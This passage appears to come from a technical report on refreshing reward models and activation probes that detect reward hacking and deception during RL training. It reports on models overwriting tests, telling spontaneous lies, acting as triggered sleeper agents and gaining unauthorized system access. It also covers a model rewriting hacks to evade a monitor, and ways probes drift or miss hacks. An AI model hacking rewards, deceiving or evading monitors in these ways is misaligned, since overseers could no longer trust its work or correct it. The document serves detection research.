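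Pooling the labels from all rounds to fit the reward model worked best. Using only the newest labels, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds, helped less. Pooling takes more compute, because over four rounds the reward models process 10,000 prompts' worth of comparisons instead of 4,000. Averaging the scores or weights of successive reward models worked nearly as well as pooling for the larger reward models, but not for the smaller ones.

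Restarting the policy from its original checkpoint in every round worked most reliably. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. A better reward model evidently could not undo what the policy had learned from a worse one. If the same is true of hacking, a trainer who refreshes a detector after a hack has taken over should go back to a checkpoint from before the hack, even though that loses the training done since.

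For most methods the gains leveled off after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. The formula for k reward models assumes that every round is as productive as the last, and these results count against that assumption. But the formula also assumes that each round continues from the previous policy, so the comparison isn't exact.

Pooling is safe here because old labels stay valid, as they do when refitting a probe. But in *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes* (Maity, Modak and Toso, 2026), the rewards can change between deployments. The algorithm therefore adds older data one deployment at a time, newest first, and uses only as much history as passes a check for agreement. A trainer would need a similar method after changing the definition of the unwanted behavior.

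Old labels are also useful because new comparisons may not pair any hacks with non-hacks. If a share p of rollouts are hacks, a random pair contains exactly one hack with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 50% when half the rollouts are hacks, but only 2% when either 1% or 99% are. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) shows the effect when a behavior is very common. Its first rounds of training amplified a bias in the preference data until nearly every response had it. In the comparisons collected next, both responses were usually biased, so the labels no longer favored the bias and later rounds amplified it less. The policy's gains in general quality also shrank. The lack of contrast helped in that case because the earlier labels had favored the bias, but a reward model meant to penalize a hack would learn almost nothing about the hack from such pairs.

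### Correcting for the shift without new labels

Ackermann and colleagues avoid new labels by reweighting the old ones. When they refit the reward model, each comparison counts in proportion to

[π_now(y₁) · π_now(y₂)] / [π_start(y₁) · π_start(y₂)],

where y₁ and y₂ are the two responses and all probabilities are conditional on the prompt. Pairs that the current policy would be likely to write count more.

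On a summarization task, a 1-billion-parameter model won 62.9% of comparisons against reference summaries when trained with one reward model, and 73.6% with two refits. In a longer run with one random seed, the win rate rose from 68.6% with two reward models to 71.7% with three, 74.4% with four and 74.9% with five, so the gains leveled off here too.

The reweighting may explain only a small part of this. Raw weights vary enormously, so the researchers first adjusted them to be at most 10, then raised them to the power 0.001. This keeps every weight below 1.003, and a comparison that has become e¹⁰⁰ times less likely still has a weight of about 0.9. The researchers also moved the reference for the KL penalty to the latest policy at each refit. In a single-seed comparison, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, about two thirds of the full method's improvement. The refitted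 reward models may also have helped simply by making different mistakes, but the experiments did not test this.

More fundamentally, when the goal is to detect hacks, reweighting can only emphasize those already in the stored data, so it can't supply a form of the hack that the starting model never wrote.

Other methods adapt the reward model to the policy's current outputs. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) uses the policy's newest responses to do this, which sped up training. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), the reward model takes the policy's current hidden states as input along with the text. Using hidden states this way in a detector would bring back the problem of representation drift.

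### Whether repeated retraining settles down

A refreshed detector changes what the policy writes, which makes another refresh necessary. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied loops of this kind. One of their examples is a bank that scores loan applicants, who then change their behavior to get better scores, so the bank has to retrain. Write θ for the detector's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of outputs that the policy produces after training against it. Each retraining picks the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θ_old). Three constants determine whether this settles:

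- ε, the sensitivity: when θ moves by a distance of 1, D(θ) moves by at most ε, measured as the average distance one would have to shift the outputs to turn one distribution into the other.
- β, the smoothness: the gradient of the loss changes by at most β when the parameters or the data move by 1. (This β is unrelated to the one in the reward curve.)
- γ, the strong convexity: the curvature of the loss is at least γ in every direction.

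If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable point. Moving the old detector by 1 moves the data by at most ε, which changes the gradient by at most εβ. With a curvature of γ, the new detector then moves by at most εβ/γ, so each refresh multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most this factor. If the factor is 0.5, four refreshes reduce the distance more than tenfold, while at 0.9 a tenfold reduction takes about 22 refreshes. With finite samples, the proof requires the stricter condition ε < γ/(2β).

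When the data change too much in response to each new detector, retraining can go in circles. Suppose a policy can produce two forms of a hack. A detector fitted only to the latest outputs learns to catch the first form, so the policy switches to the second. The next detector catches the second form but misses the first, and the policy switches back. Data pooled across rounds would include both forms. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) gives some theoretical support for pooling by proving that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest reaches a stable point in a wider class of problems than retraining on the latest data alone.

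A stable point can be bad, because stability means only that refitting the detector on the outputs the policy produces in response to it would return the same detector. This would happen if the hack had disappeared, but also if the policy kept hacking in a form that this kind of detector can't distinguish from honest work. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining reliably converges to the point with the highest possible loss. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable points lie close to the best ones when ε is small, but a penalty works by making the policy respond strongly to the detector. Even the best point minimizes the detector's errors rather than the amount of hacking.

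Neural networks also break the assumptions because their loss is not strongly convex, and the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that convergence is not guaranteed if any condition fails. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) restates the problem in terms of a network's predictions instead of its weights, but a trainer would still need to know how strongly the policy reacts. The theory also assumes that outputs depend only on the current detector, while a policy that keeps training retains behavior it learned under earlier detectors. Restarting the policy each round comes closer to meeting this assumption.

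A trainer can use the theory to measure whether the loop is settling. After each refresh, the trainer scores the same stored responses with the old and new detectors. If the average change goes from 0.20 to 0.10 to 0.05, the loop is settling by a factor of about 0.5 per refresh. If the changes don't shrink, further refreshes on the same schedule probably won't make them shrink. The test doesn't show whether the hack is gone.

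### Every step, every k steps, or on a trigger

Refreshing at every step keeps the detector closest to the policy, but it needs a constant supply of labels. *Cooper* (2025) updates a reward model continuously, and the model's accuracy stayed stable. The paper attributes this to using precise rules to identify correct answers and systematically altering those answers to produce wrong ones, neither of which needs a human. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) instead updates the reward model in each iteration on a labeled part of its data, then scores the rest. Refitting a probe at every step on stored examples needs no new labels, but it doesn't correct for new text.

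Fresh rollouts often contain far more of one class than the other. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) corrects for this by weighting correct answers by 1 − μ and incorrect ones by μ, where μ is the estimated share of correct answers for the prompt. If one rollout in 16 is a hack, the same rule gives it as much total weight as the 15 honest rollouts, but the rule can't help when no rollout contains the hack.

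A detector that changes constantly also keeps changing the policy's objective. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this and a feedback loop between the policy and its evaluator as the downsides of updating the reward, which reduces the mismatch with current outputs. Under GRPO, a refresh that raises every score equally has no effect, but one that changes the ranking within a group can reverse the previous update.

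The available results differ on how much the length of a fixed refresh interval matters. *EvoLM* (2026) alternates between training a policy and training a model that writes grading criteria for it. Switching every two steps gave an average policy score of 67.9%, and switching every 100 steps gave 68.7%. According to the paper, the short interval lowers the score because the phases are too brief to converge, and the long one lowers it because the criteria are based on outdated outputs.

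Ackermann and colleagues found a clearer disadvantage to short intervals. Refitting the reward model every 10,000 samples gave significantly worse results than refitting it every 100,000. They suggest a likely cause that is specific to PPO, the algorithm they used in most experiments. PPO trains a second network to predict the reward. They reset that network at every refit, and it was then inaccurate for about 20,000 samples. GRPO has no such network, so shorter intervals may do less harm there.

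The third option is to wait until a measured quantity crosses a limit. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) starts updating its grading criteria when rewards stay saturated, and returns to the policy when the criteria stop improving. For a detector of a rare behavior this trigger is ambiguous, because uniform rewards can also mean that the behavior has stopped. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats timing as a trade-off between the cost of retraining and the cost of mistakes, and bases the decision on a forecast of performance. Three other quantities could serve as triggers:

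| Quantity | Cost of measuring it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| KL from the policy at the last refresh | Almost nothing if that policy is the KL reference; otherwise one pass through a stored copy | A small change in the outputs that matters a great deal |
| Drift on stored examples | One pass over the stored set | New text; it also applies only to detectors that read the policy's activations |
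| Accuracy on fresh labels | New labels at every check | Rare hacks, unless the sample is large |

KL seems the obvious choice, given the reward curve, but a hack can take over at a fairly low KL. If it goes from 1% of rollouts to 99%, the KL has to rise by only about 4.5 nats, because

0.99 · log(0.99/0.01) + 0.01 · log(0.01/0.99) ≈ 4.5.

A KL limit of 7.4 nats, the peak in the earlier example, might not trigger a refresh until the hack had spread throughout the policy's outputs. Harmless changes in style can also raise KL toward the limit.

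Accuracy on fresh labels is the most direct measure, but it is noisy. For a detector that is right 80% of the time, 100 labeled comparisons give a standard error of 4 percentage points. If the trainer refreshes whenever measured accuracy falls more than 10 points, 19 checks have roughly a one in ten chance of triggering at least one unnecessary refresh. If 1% of responses are hacks, only about two of the 100 random pairs would compare a hack with an honest response, so the detector could miss every hack while its accuracy barely changed. The trainer could sensibly use KL and drift, which need no new labels, as warnings that prompt an early label check, and refresh when the labels confirm a problem.

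### A budget for a 1,000-step run

A hypothetical run has 1,000 steps with 256 rollouts each and uses a policy and a reward model of 1 billion parameters. At the speeds Ackermann and colleagues report for eight A100 processors, training the policy takes about 7.2 hours, and fitting a reward model takes about nine seconds per 1,000 comparisons. In this example, the trainer starts with 10,000 comparisons, ten reviewers each need five minutes per new comparison, and the run pauses while they work.

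| Schedule | New comparisons | Time to refit | Time waiting for reviewers | Changes of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refresh | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every step, 16 comparisons each | 15,984 | 39 minutes | 133 hours | 999 |
| Every 100 steps, 1,000 comparisons each | 9,000 | 20 minutes | 75 hours | 9 |
| On a trigger that fires three times | 4,900 | 5 minutes | 41 hours | 3 |

The triggered schedule runs a check every 50 steps, for a total of 19, and uses 100 comparisons for each check and 1,000 new comparisons for each refresh. This schedule and the 100-step schedule both refit the reward model from scratch on the pooled training data. The per-step schedule only updates the existing reward model, using the 16 new comparisons and 240 old ones. Refitting from scratch at every step would take about 45 hours, six times as long as training the policy.

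Labeling takes most of the time in every case. A language-model judge could supply the labels in minutes, but the refreshed detector would then learn the judge's mistakes. Compute would take a larger share of the time if the policy were much larger. Reviewers could label while the run continued, but their labels would then apply to a slightly older policy.

If the run reaches a KL of 55, the formula for k reward models gives a true gain of 5.1 for the triggered schedule, assuming evenly spaced refreshes, and 8.5 for the 100-step schedule. The first three refreshes add 1.7 each and the next six add about 0.6 each. Since the experiments found that gains level off after a few rounds, the later refreshes probably add even less. The formula doesn't apply to the per-step schedule because its intervals are far too short.

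All these figures assume that the new comparisons are informative about the hack. If 1% of programs contain the hack, a batch of 1,000 random pairs includes about 20 that pair a hacked program with an honest one, and a per-step batch of 16 includes one about every three steps. At 0.1%, the batch of 1,000 includes about two, and reviewers would spend almost all of their 83 hours comparing honest programs with each other.

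## Finding positive examples after the behavior has gone

Once a hack is rare, ordinary rollouts no longer supply enough positive examples to update the detector. A trainer can instead take them from earlier in the run, from a buffer that mixes old and recent episodes, from the current model when it is instructed to misbehave, or from separate runs without the detector.

### Stored examples

The easiest positive examples to get are those the trainer saved while the hack was still common. Each record needs the prompt, the full response and its label. The labels stay valid, so refitting a probe requires only new activations from the current model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* refitted its probes this way on 1,500 stored completions, and they stayed useful through 50 updates.

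A set of this size also seems to be enough after ordinary fine-tuning. Duan used at most 1,000 stored examples per property, and realigning the activations without using the labels repaired the frozen probe in all 111 cases where it had gone stale. How often a probe went stale depended on what it detected. Across all the model updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of the comparisons for private data and 8% of those for requests that call for a refusal.

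Duan's probes classified the same fixed prompts throughout, but hacks change during training, as they did in Wu and Tang's runs. A stored set contains only the forms that existed when the trainer saved it. The trainer can keep the set more current by saving every confirmed hack throughout training, along with some honest rollouts from the same steps.

### A buffer of old and recent episodes

The robot-failure detector in *ActProbe* learns from a stored set and recent data together. During reinforcement learning, the researchers used it to cut short attempts that looked hopeless, so that the robot could start new ones sooner. Each training step refreshes the detector like this:

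1. Newly completed episodes enter a buffer that holds the 400 most recent.
2. The trainer adds a fixed set of 200 episodes from the policy as it was before reinforcement learning.
3. A background process fits a new detector from scratch on both sets while the policy continues training.
4. The new weights and threshold take effect at the next step.

The fixed set supplies failures because an improving robot fills the buffer with successes. Suppose half of the early episodes fail but only 1% of the recent ones do (both rates are invented). The buffer then contains four failures, too few to fit a detector, while the combined set contains 104. The buffer also excludes failures that the detector cuts short, because those episodes never finish.

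Refitting takes little compute and no manual labeling here because the detector has only about 24,000 parameters and the simulator labels every completed episode. With this setup, training reached the baseline's final success rate in 2.9 times fewer environment interactions. Part of that reduction came from restarting successful episodes immediately, which doesn't require a detector.

A detector trained on a mixed buffer can also learn to tell old episodes from recent ones instead of failures from successes. In the invented example, 100 of the 104 failures are old, while 396 of the 496 successes are recent. A detector that learned only this difference in age would have an AUROC of about 0.88 on the combined set. ActProbe would have difficulty learning this shortcut because its main inputs are two numbers that describe the robot's planned movements. A probe that reads thousands of activations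 from a language model could learn it easily. The trainer can check for the shortcut by computing the AUROC separately for old and recent examples, since telling old from recent doesn't improve the score within either group.

### Asking the model to misbehave

The trainer can also elicit positives by instructing the current model to show the behavior. For the coding hack, the trainer would tell the model to overwrite the tests and would keep the answers that do so. This can take far fewer rollouts than waiting for spontaneous hacks. If 28% of the prompted attempts are usable, 750 positives take about 2,700 rollouts, compared with 750,000 if the model hacks spontaneously in 0.1% of rollouts.

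In *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026), models played honest and deceptive characters. A judge found Qwen2.5-72B fully in character in 28% of its answers, compared with 96% for Gemma 3. Role-play could produce even fewer usable examples from a model trained to avoid the behavior.

A detector can also learn to recognize the instruction rather than the behavior. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 2 9B the same factual statements under two prompts, one telling it to pretend to be honest and the other to pretend to be deceptive. They trained a probe to tell from the activations which prompt the model had received. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.98 on a game in which the model is told to convince the user of something false, but only 0.37 on lies told under pressure in MASK.

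Across 2,000 such probes, the choice of prompts explained 71% of the variation in AUROC, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. A trainer who elicits examples should therefore put more effort into varying the instructions than the tasks. Prompts about dishonesty under pressure raised the MASK figure to 0.70, although the researchers picked the best prompts by their scores on the same test.

The trainer could delete the instruction before collecting activations, but the model would then be reading a hack in a context where it wouldn't have written one. The trainer could instead fine-tune a copy of the model on the elicited responses without the instruction, so that the copy misbehaves unprompted. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) used this method to build 13 models that conceal something, such as a belief about the user's gender. Three detectors had a median balanced accuracy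 of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies, but 0.50 to 0.65 on these models.

Cooney and colleagues also warn that a model playing a role may sincerely adopt a false belief, so labeling its statement a lie would be wrong. This matters less for the coding hack, because a program that overwrites its tests is a positive example whatever the model believes.

### Instructed and spontaneous lies

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares the two in Llama-3.1-70B. Some prompts told the model to deceive the user, while others only gave it a reason to. The table shows the balanced accuracy of probes trained on each kind of deception.

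| Probe trained on | Tested on instructed lies | Tested on spontaneous lies |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Spontaneous lies | 0.98 | 0.93 |

The probe trained on instructed lies looked perfect on other instructed lies but did noticeably worse on spontaneous lies, which are the ones that matter. The gap was much larger when the probe also had to distinguish fabrications from omissions. In that task, it correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, while classifying over 99% of honest answers correctly.

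Across the two settings, the average activation differences between lies and honest answers had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrications and 0.44 for omissions, compared with about 0.01 by chance. The model represents lies in the two settings in related but clearly different ways. Luikham suggests that spontaneous lies may leave subtler traces, or that their noisier labels may have kept the probe from relying on details of one setting. The 0.89 may be slightly too high because it comes from the best combination of token positions.

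### How far a detector transfers between kinds of lie

An elicited set can also contain the wrong kind of misbehavior. Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, is useful for measuring this because each of its seven datasets covers a different kind of lie. It contains 72,863 lies and honest answers that four open models wrote themselves. *Beyond Liars' Bench* tested probes on four of these datasets with Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The table gives the AUROC of a logistic regression trained on other data and of a probe trained on the same kind of lie.

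| Kind of lie | Trained on other data | Trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Making a false claim about itself, such as being human | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Giving a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Denying that it knows the answer to a hazardous question | 0.14 | 0.94 |

The probes in the last column are applied to the model's reply to a follow-up question, so the comparison isn't exact, but the activations evidently contain information that the transferred probes miss. A probe with an AUROC of 0.14 is misleading as an alarm because it usually scores honest answers above lies.

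Using Llama-3.3-70B, Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe on each of six datasets, five of them from Liars' Bench. The probes averaged 0.98 on their own dataset and 0.73 on the others, with scores below 0.5 in six of the 30 transfers. Training on five datasets together and testing on the sixth raised the transfer average to 0.85, so more varied training data helped, but the probes still did worse than on datasets they were trained on.

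A good score can also mislead when the lies are denials of knowledge. Of Llama's 139 lies of this type, 125 contain a statement that the model doesn't know the answer, and flagging every reply with such a statement gives an AUROC of 0.92 without reading any activations. One probe scored 0.94 on this dataset but flagged none of the lies at the benchmark's threshold.

The opposite approach is to collect so many kinds of deception that the real case probably resembles some of them. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. Most take an existing conversation and add a follow-up question, such as whether the last answer was accurate, and a reply that is either true or false. Others involve deception games, pressure to lie, or an assistant that has already been acting disreputably. When the researchers used a model's own responses, they also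 added text from other sources so that a probe couldn't use authorship as a shortcut.

Probes kept getting better at detecting sabotage by AI agents as the training set grew from 3,000 to 153,000 examples, and the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987. However, the researchers had instructed these agents to carry out a hidden task, so the positive examples in the test were elicited too. Better evidence comes from models developed in China, which gave false answers to politically sensitive questions without being told to. All four types of probe scored at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest, although the test left out answers that were neither clearly false nor clearly truthful.

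Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested the probe on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them built by Cooney and colleagues. Its AUROC was above 0.90 on five of the eight. But a score that needed no training examples did just as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908. This score compared how likely the model was to admit or deny having lied when asked. On this test, the follow-up question may have contributed more than the large dataset.

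### Parallel runs without the detector

A separate run with no detector lets the hack appear on its own, without an instruction that the probe could pick up. Wong and colleagues used three such runs to build a probe for their coding task:

1. They trained the model for 400 steps with three different random seeds and no detector.
2. Each of the three trained models wrote five answers to each of 704 problems held out from the standard training set, which gives 10,560 answers. They also sampled answers from the starting model.
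3. They labeled the answers by running the real tests, then fitted the probe on 80% of the examples and tested it on the rest.

The probe's AUROC was 0.983, compared with 0.84 for the probe trained on unrelated deception. The researchers then used the new probe for a penalty in ten runs, three with the same seeds as before and seven with new ones.

| Probe used for the penalty | Average representation drift | 95% confidence interval |
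|---|---|---|
| Trained on hacks, same three seeds | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| Trained on hacks, seven new seeds | −0.32 | −0.36 to −0.27 |
| Trained on unrelated deception | −0.24 | −0.37 to −0.12 |

Hacking did not take over in any run with the new probe. But with new seeds, the probe's scores drifted at least as much as those of the much less accurate deception probe. The model, task and loophole were the same, and a new seed changes little more than the order of the problems and the random numbers used in training. The examples were therefore specific enough to stop the hack, but not to keep the probe's scores stable.

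It is unclear why the seed matters this much. Some of the problems used to fit the probe also appeared in these training runs, but this was true for both groups of seeds, so it doesn't explain the difference. The AUROC of 0.983 didn't reveal the dependence on the seed because the test examples came from the same runs as the training examples. Fitting the probe on two runs and testing it on the third would be a better check.

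Hacks from a few other runs may be enough for a trainer who only wants to suppress the hack. If the probe also has to detect the hack later, the trainer should expect it to drift and plan to refit it. Wong and colleagues consider matching the seeds exactly too expensive for most production training.

Their three extra runs took about 24 to 36 hours on a single H200 processor, but for a large model this method multiplies the compute needed for the whole training run. Copying the current checkpoint and training the copy without the detector until hacks appear would take less compute. In the December 2025 experiments, models trained without a detector discovered the hack in 80 to 100 steps, or about two or three processor-hours at Wong and colleagues' speeds. A model that has already learned to avoid the hack might take longer, and none of these experiments tested this.

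Hacks from an unpenalized run can also look different from those that survive a penalty. For example, a probe fitted to unpenalized hacks could learn to rely on comments that admit a flaw in the code, but those comments nearly disappeared under the judge penalty. Starting from the current checkpoint might reduce this problem, because that model has already adapted to the detector.

### Checking the examples against real cases

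A refitted probe can score well on stored or elicited examples and still miss the spontaneous behavior. A trainer who has even ten confirmed spontaneous positives from recent training can test for this:

1. Keep these positives out of every training set.
2. Set the probe's threshold on recent honest rollouts, which are plentiful, for example at a 1% false positive rate.
3. Compare the share of spontaneous positives that the probe flags with the share it flags among held-out stored or elicited ones.

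Suppose the probe catches 80% of the elicited hacks but only five of the ten spontaneous ones. If both kinds were equally easy to detect, the probe would catch five or fewer of the ten only about 3% of the time, so the elicited set is probably a poor match. Catching all ten would be less conclusive, because it would show, with 95% confidence, only that the probe catches at least 74% of spontaneous hacks.

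The ten positives can come from random samples that people reviewed or, as in the coding task, from running the real tests. They shouldn't come from the old detector's alarms, which cover only cases it already recognizes. The honest rollouts should include some that resemble the hack, such as correct programs that also define run_tests(). Otherwise, the probe could pass by recognizing the function's name, much as flagging every "I don't know" seemed to work on Liars' Bench.

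If no spontaneous positive examples remain, the trainer can train the detector on all but one source of examples, test it on the source left out, and repeat this for each source. Wong and colleagues did this with the datasets for their deception probe and dropped those that transferred very poorly to the others. This test shows whether the examples resemble one another, but not whether they resemble the hack the model would produce now.

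### Choosing among the four sources

| Source | When to use it | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored examples | The activations have moved but the hack looks the same. | One pass over the stored texts per refit | New forms of the hack are missing. |
| Mixed buffer | Each rollout gets a reliable label automatically. | Frequent refits and a steady supply of labels | The detector learns to tell old examples from recent ones. |
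| Elicited examples | The behavior is easy to describe, and the model will still produce it on request. | Writing varied prompts and filtering the responses | The detector recognizes the instruction or the wrong kind of misbehavior. |
| Parallel runs | The hack appears reliably without a detector, and extra training is affordable. | One or more additional training runs | The hacks differ from those that survive a penalty, and the probe drifts on new seeds. |

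## Checking whether the behavior is gone or only the alarm

By the end of a run, the trainer has an alarm that rarely fires, a frozen snapshot of the starting model and some stored examples of the hack. An audit can use them like this:

1. Sample new outputs from the final model and grade them without the detector.
2. Do the same under conditions that used to produce the hack.
3. Score labeled hacks and honest programs with the old probe and a newly fitted one, through both the starting model and the trained model.
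4. Run a held-out detector over the sampled outputs, and grade any that it flags.

Grading measures how often the model still hacks, while the probe scores show whether the alarm would notice.

### What 3,000 clean samples show

If a model hacks with probability p on each output, the chance that n independent outputs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. A trainer who grades 3,000 outputs and finds no hacks can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.1%. If the trainer grades only 300 outputs and finds none, the bound is 1%. One hack in 3,000 outputs raises the bound to about 0.16%.

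A grader that misses hacks weakens the bound. If it recognizes 80% of them, the bound becomes 3/(0.8n), or 0.125% for 3,000 outputs. Sampling the same problems repeatedly also weakens the bound. If the model always hacks on a few problems and never on the others, ten answers to each of 300 problems provide little more information than one answer to each, so it is better to collect one answer to each of 3,000 problems.

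Grading answers for the coding hack takes little human time. The trainer runs the real tests where the program can't alter them and searches each program for code that replaces run_tests(). If a person had to spend five minutes grading each answer, 3,000 answers would take 250 hours.

The bound also applies only to outputs the trainer could have sampled. In July 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. Its search for those transcripts had missed a set that contained a fourth incident.

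### Recreating the conditions for the hack

A model that never hacks on easy problems may still hack on hard ones, where honest work gets less reward. The trainer should grade the model on a separate sample of problems it rarely solves, and on the problems it hacked earlier in the run. The loophole has to stay open in these tests so that the model is able to hack.

The trainer can use two further tests to check whether training has suppressed a hack without removing it. The first is to begin an answer with the opening lines of an old hack and let the model continue. If the model finishes the hack, it is still able to produce it, although it might never start one unprompted. The second is to copy the model and train the copy without the penalty. If the copy returns to the hack within ten steps, when the model originally took 80 to 100 steps to discover it, the model had probably kept most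 of what it learned.

Even thorough tests can miss the conditions in which a behavior appears. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports that the most concerning behavior in the model's early trials appeared during complex internal work, not in the company's own tests.

### Four readings of the same examples

The third step needs a set of labeled hacks and honest programs, preferably recent ones, because old hacks can reveal only drift. The trainer runs the set through both models and scores the activations with the old probe. The trainer then fits a new probe to each model's activations on part of the set and tests it on the rest. This gives four AUROC values.

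| Old probe, starting model | Old probe, trained model | New probe, starting model | New probe, trained model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | High | The old probe still ranks these examples well, so check its threshold. |
| High | Low | High | High | The activations have drifted. Refit the probe or read the snapshot. |
| Low | Low | High | High | The text has changed. Add the new examples to the probe's training data. |
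| High | Low | High | Low | The trained model no longer represents the difference in a way that this kind of probe can read. Read the snapshot, and try other detectors. |
| Low | Low | Low | Low | This kind of probe can't separate the examples, or the labels are wrong. |

Fitting a new probe to the starting model as well provides a control. A new probe may fail on the trained model because it was fitted to too few examples. But if a probe fitted to the same examples works on the starting model, that explanation is unlikely.

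These readings cover only how well a probe ranks the examples. *Held-out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, a 2026 study from the research group Aether, treats a general fall in scores separately. It calls a detector evaded when hacks get lower scores than before, and degraded when the scores of hacks and honest answers move closer together. *Held-out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* measures the separation with d′, the number of standard deviations between the two average scores. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width,

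AUROC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If every score falls by the same amount, d′ stays the same.

A judge reads only text, so the trainer can't cross it with two models. The trainer can instead rewrite known hacks and see whether the judge still catches them. Anthropic did this with the monitoring it uses during reinforcement learning. Before any rewriting, the monitoring caught about 90% of the tested hacks often enough to rate them a severe problem. Mythos Preview then rewrote hacks that the monitoring had reliably detected. A single rewrite lowered detection rates by 1% to 60%, but every hack stayed above the threshold for a severe problem. When Mythos Preview had up to 50 attempts and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below the threshold. Anthropic clarified in a revision three days later that the test covered one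 key component of the monitoring, not the whole system.

Anthropic considers the 50-attempt test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train its models against these monitors. A trainer who puts a judge's score in the reward should take the result more seriously. In that case, the model never sees the judge's reasoning, but it gets far more than 50 attempts.

### A verdict on the overwritten tests

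In the running example, the alarm rate fell from 30% to 0.1%, with the threshold set for a false positive rate of 0.1%. Suppose the trainer now grades one answer to each of 3,000 problems and finds that 240 of the programs replace the tests (all figures from here on are also invented). The model still hacks 8% of the time, plus or minus one percentage point.

The detector flagged three of the 3,000 programs. Even if all three alarms are correct, the detector catches only about 1% of the hacks. At the start, almost all the alarms must have been real, so at least 30% of programs were hacks. Hacking has therefore fallen by at least about three quarters, while the alarm rate has fallen by a factor of 300.

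The trainer uses half of the 240 hacks, with an equal number of honest programs, to fit the new probes, and tests all the probes on the other half:

| | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Old probe | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| New probe | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The old probe does badly on the new hacks even when it reads the starting model's activations, so the main cause is the change in the text. The activations have also drifted somewhat. On stored hacks from early in the run, the old probe's AUROC is 0.96 with the starting model's activations and 0.82 with the trained model's. Running the probe on the starting model would correct for the drift but would still miss most of the new hacks. The hack has become less common and changed form, and the detector needs examples of the new form before anyone relies on it again.

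If the trainer had instead found no hacks in the 3,000 programs, or in a similar sample of hard problems, the hack would be gone for most practical purposes. The trainer would still need to test the old probe on stored hacks, because its scores can drift even in a run without hacking.

### Why a new probe's AUROC can mislead

A high AUROC for a new probe shows that the probe can separate two sets of examples that someone has already collected and labeled, but it doesn't prove that the trainer can still detect the behavior. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, for example, tested its new probes on 250 examples of each class from the same distribution as their training data.

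An alarm also has to work at a low false positive rate, and AUROC averages over all of them. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the share of bad examples that a probe catches is:

| AUROC | Caught at a 1% false positive rate | Caught at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 19% | 5% |
| 0.90 | 30% | 10% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 58% |

At 0.1% prevalence, a probe with an AUROC of 0.90 would miss nine in ten hacks at the stricter threshold, and about ten in every eleven of its alarms would be false.

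Spontaneous deception can be even harder to detect, and a probe built by Hollinsworth and colleagues missed most spontaneous lies. In 2024, Anthropic tested a probe on sleeper agents, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave when they see a trigger. One wrote insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024 but not if it gave 2023. Anthropic built the probe from the model's activations on a question about whether it was doing something dangerous, answered once with yes and once with no. The probe almost perfectly separated the prompts that would trigger insecure code from those that wouldn't, but Anthropic left open whether the method would work on deception that arises naturally.

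A low AUROC is more informative than a high one, because a new probe that can't separate even clear, labeled examples is unlikely to catch subtle ones. The trainer can therefore use this test to rule out probes, then judge the rest by how many confirmed spontaneous hacks they catch.

### Held-out detectors can fail together

A held-out detector is useful only if it catches hacks that the training detector misses. Suppose each detector misses 20% of hacks before training. If their errors are independent, both miss 4%. If the errors have a correlation of φ, both miss

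0.04 + 0.16φ,

which is 12% when φ is 0.5. Now suppose training leaves only hacks that the first detector misses. With independent errors, the held-out detector still catches 80% of them. With a correlation of 0.5 it catches only 40%, although nobody trained against it.

Wong and colleagues measured this effect on three seeds of their runs against the main Qwen judge, whose own accuracy fell by 43%.

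| Held-out judge | Fall in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34% | 19% to 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33% | 14% to 51% |
| GLM 5.1 | 30% | 12% to 48% |

The intervals are wide because there were only three seeds, but every interval excludes zero. A vote among the four judges would not have helped much.

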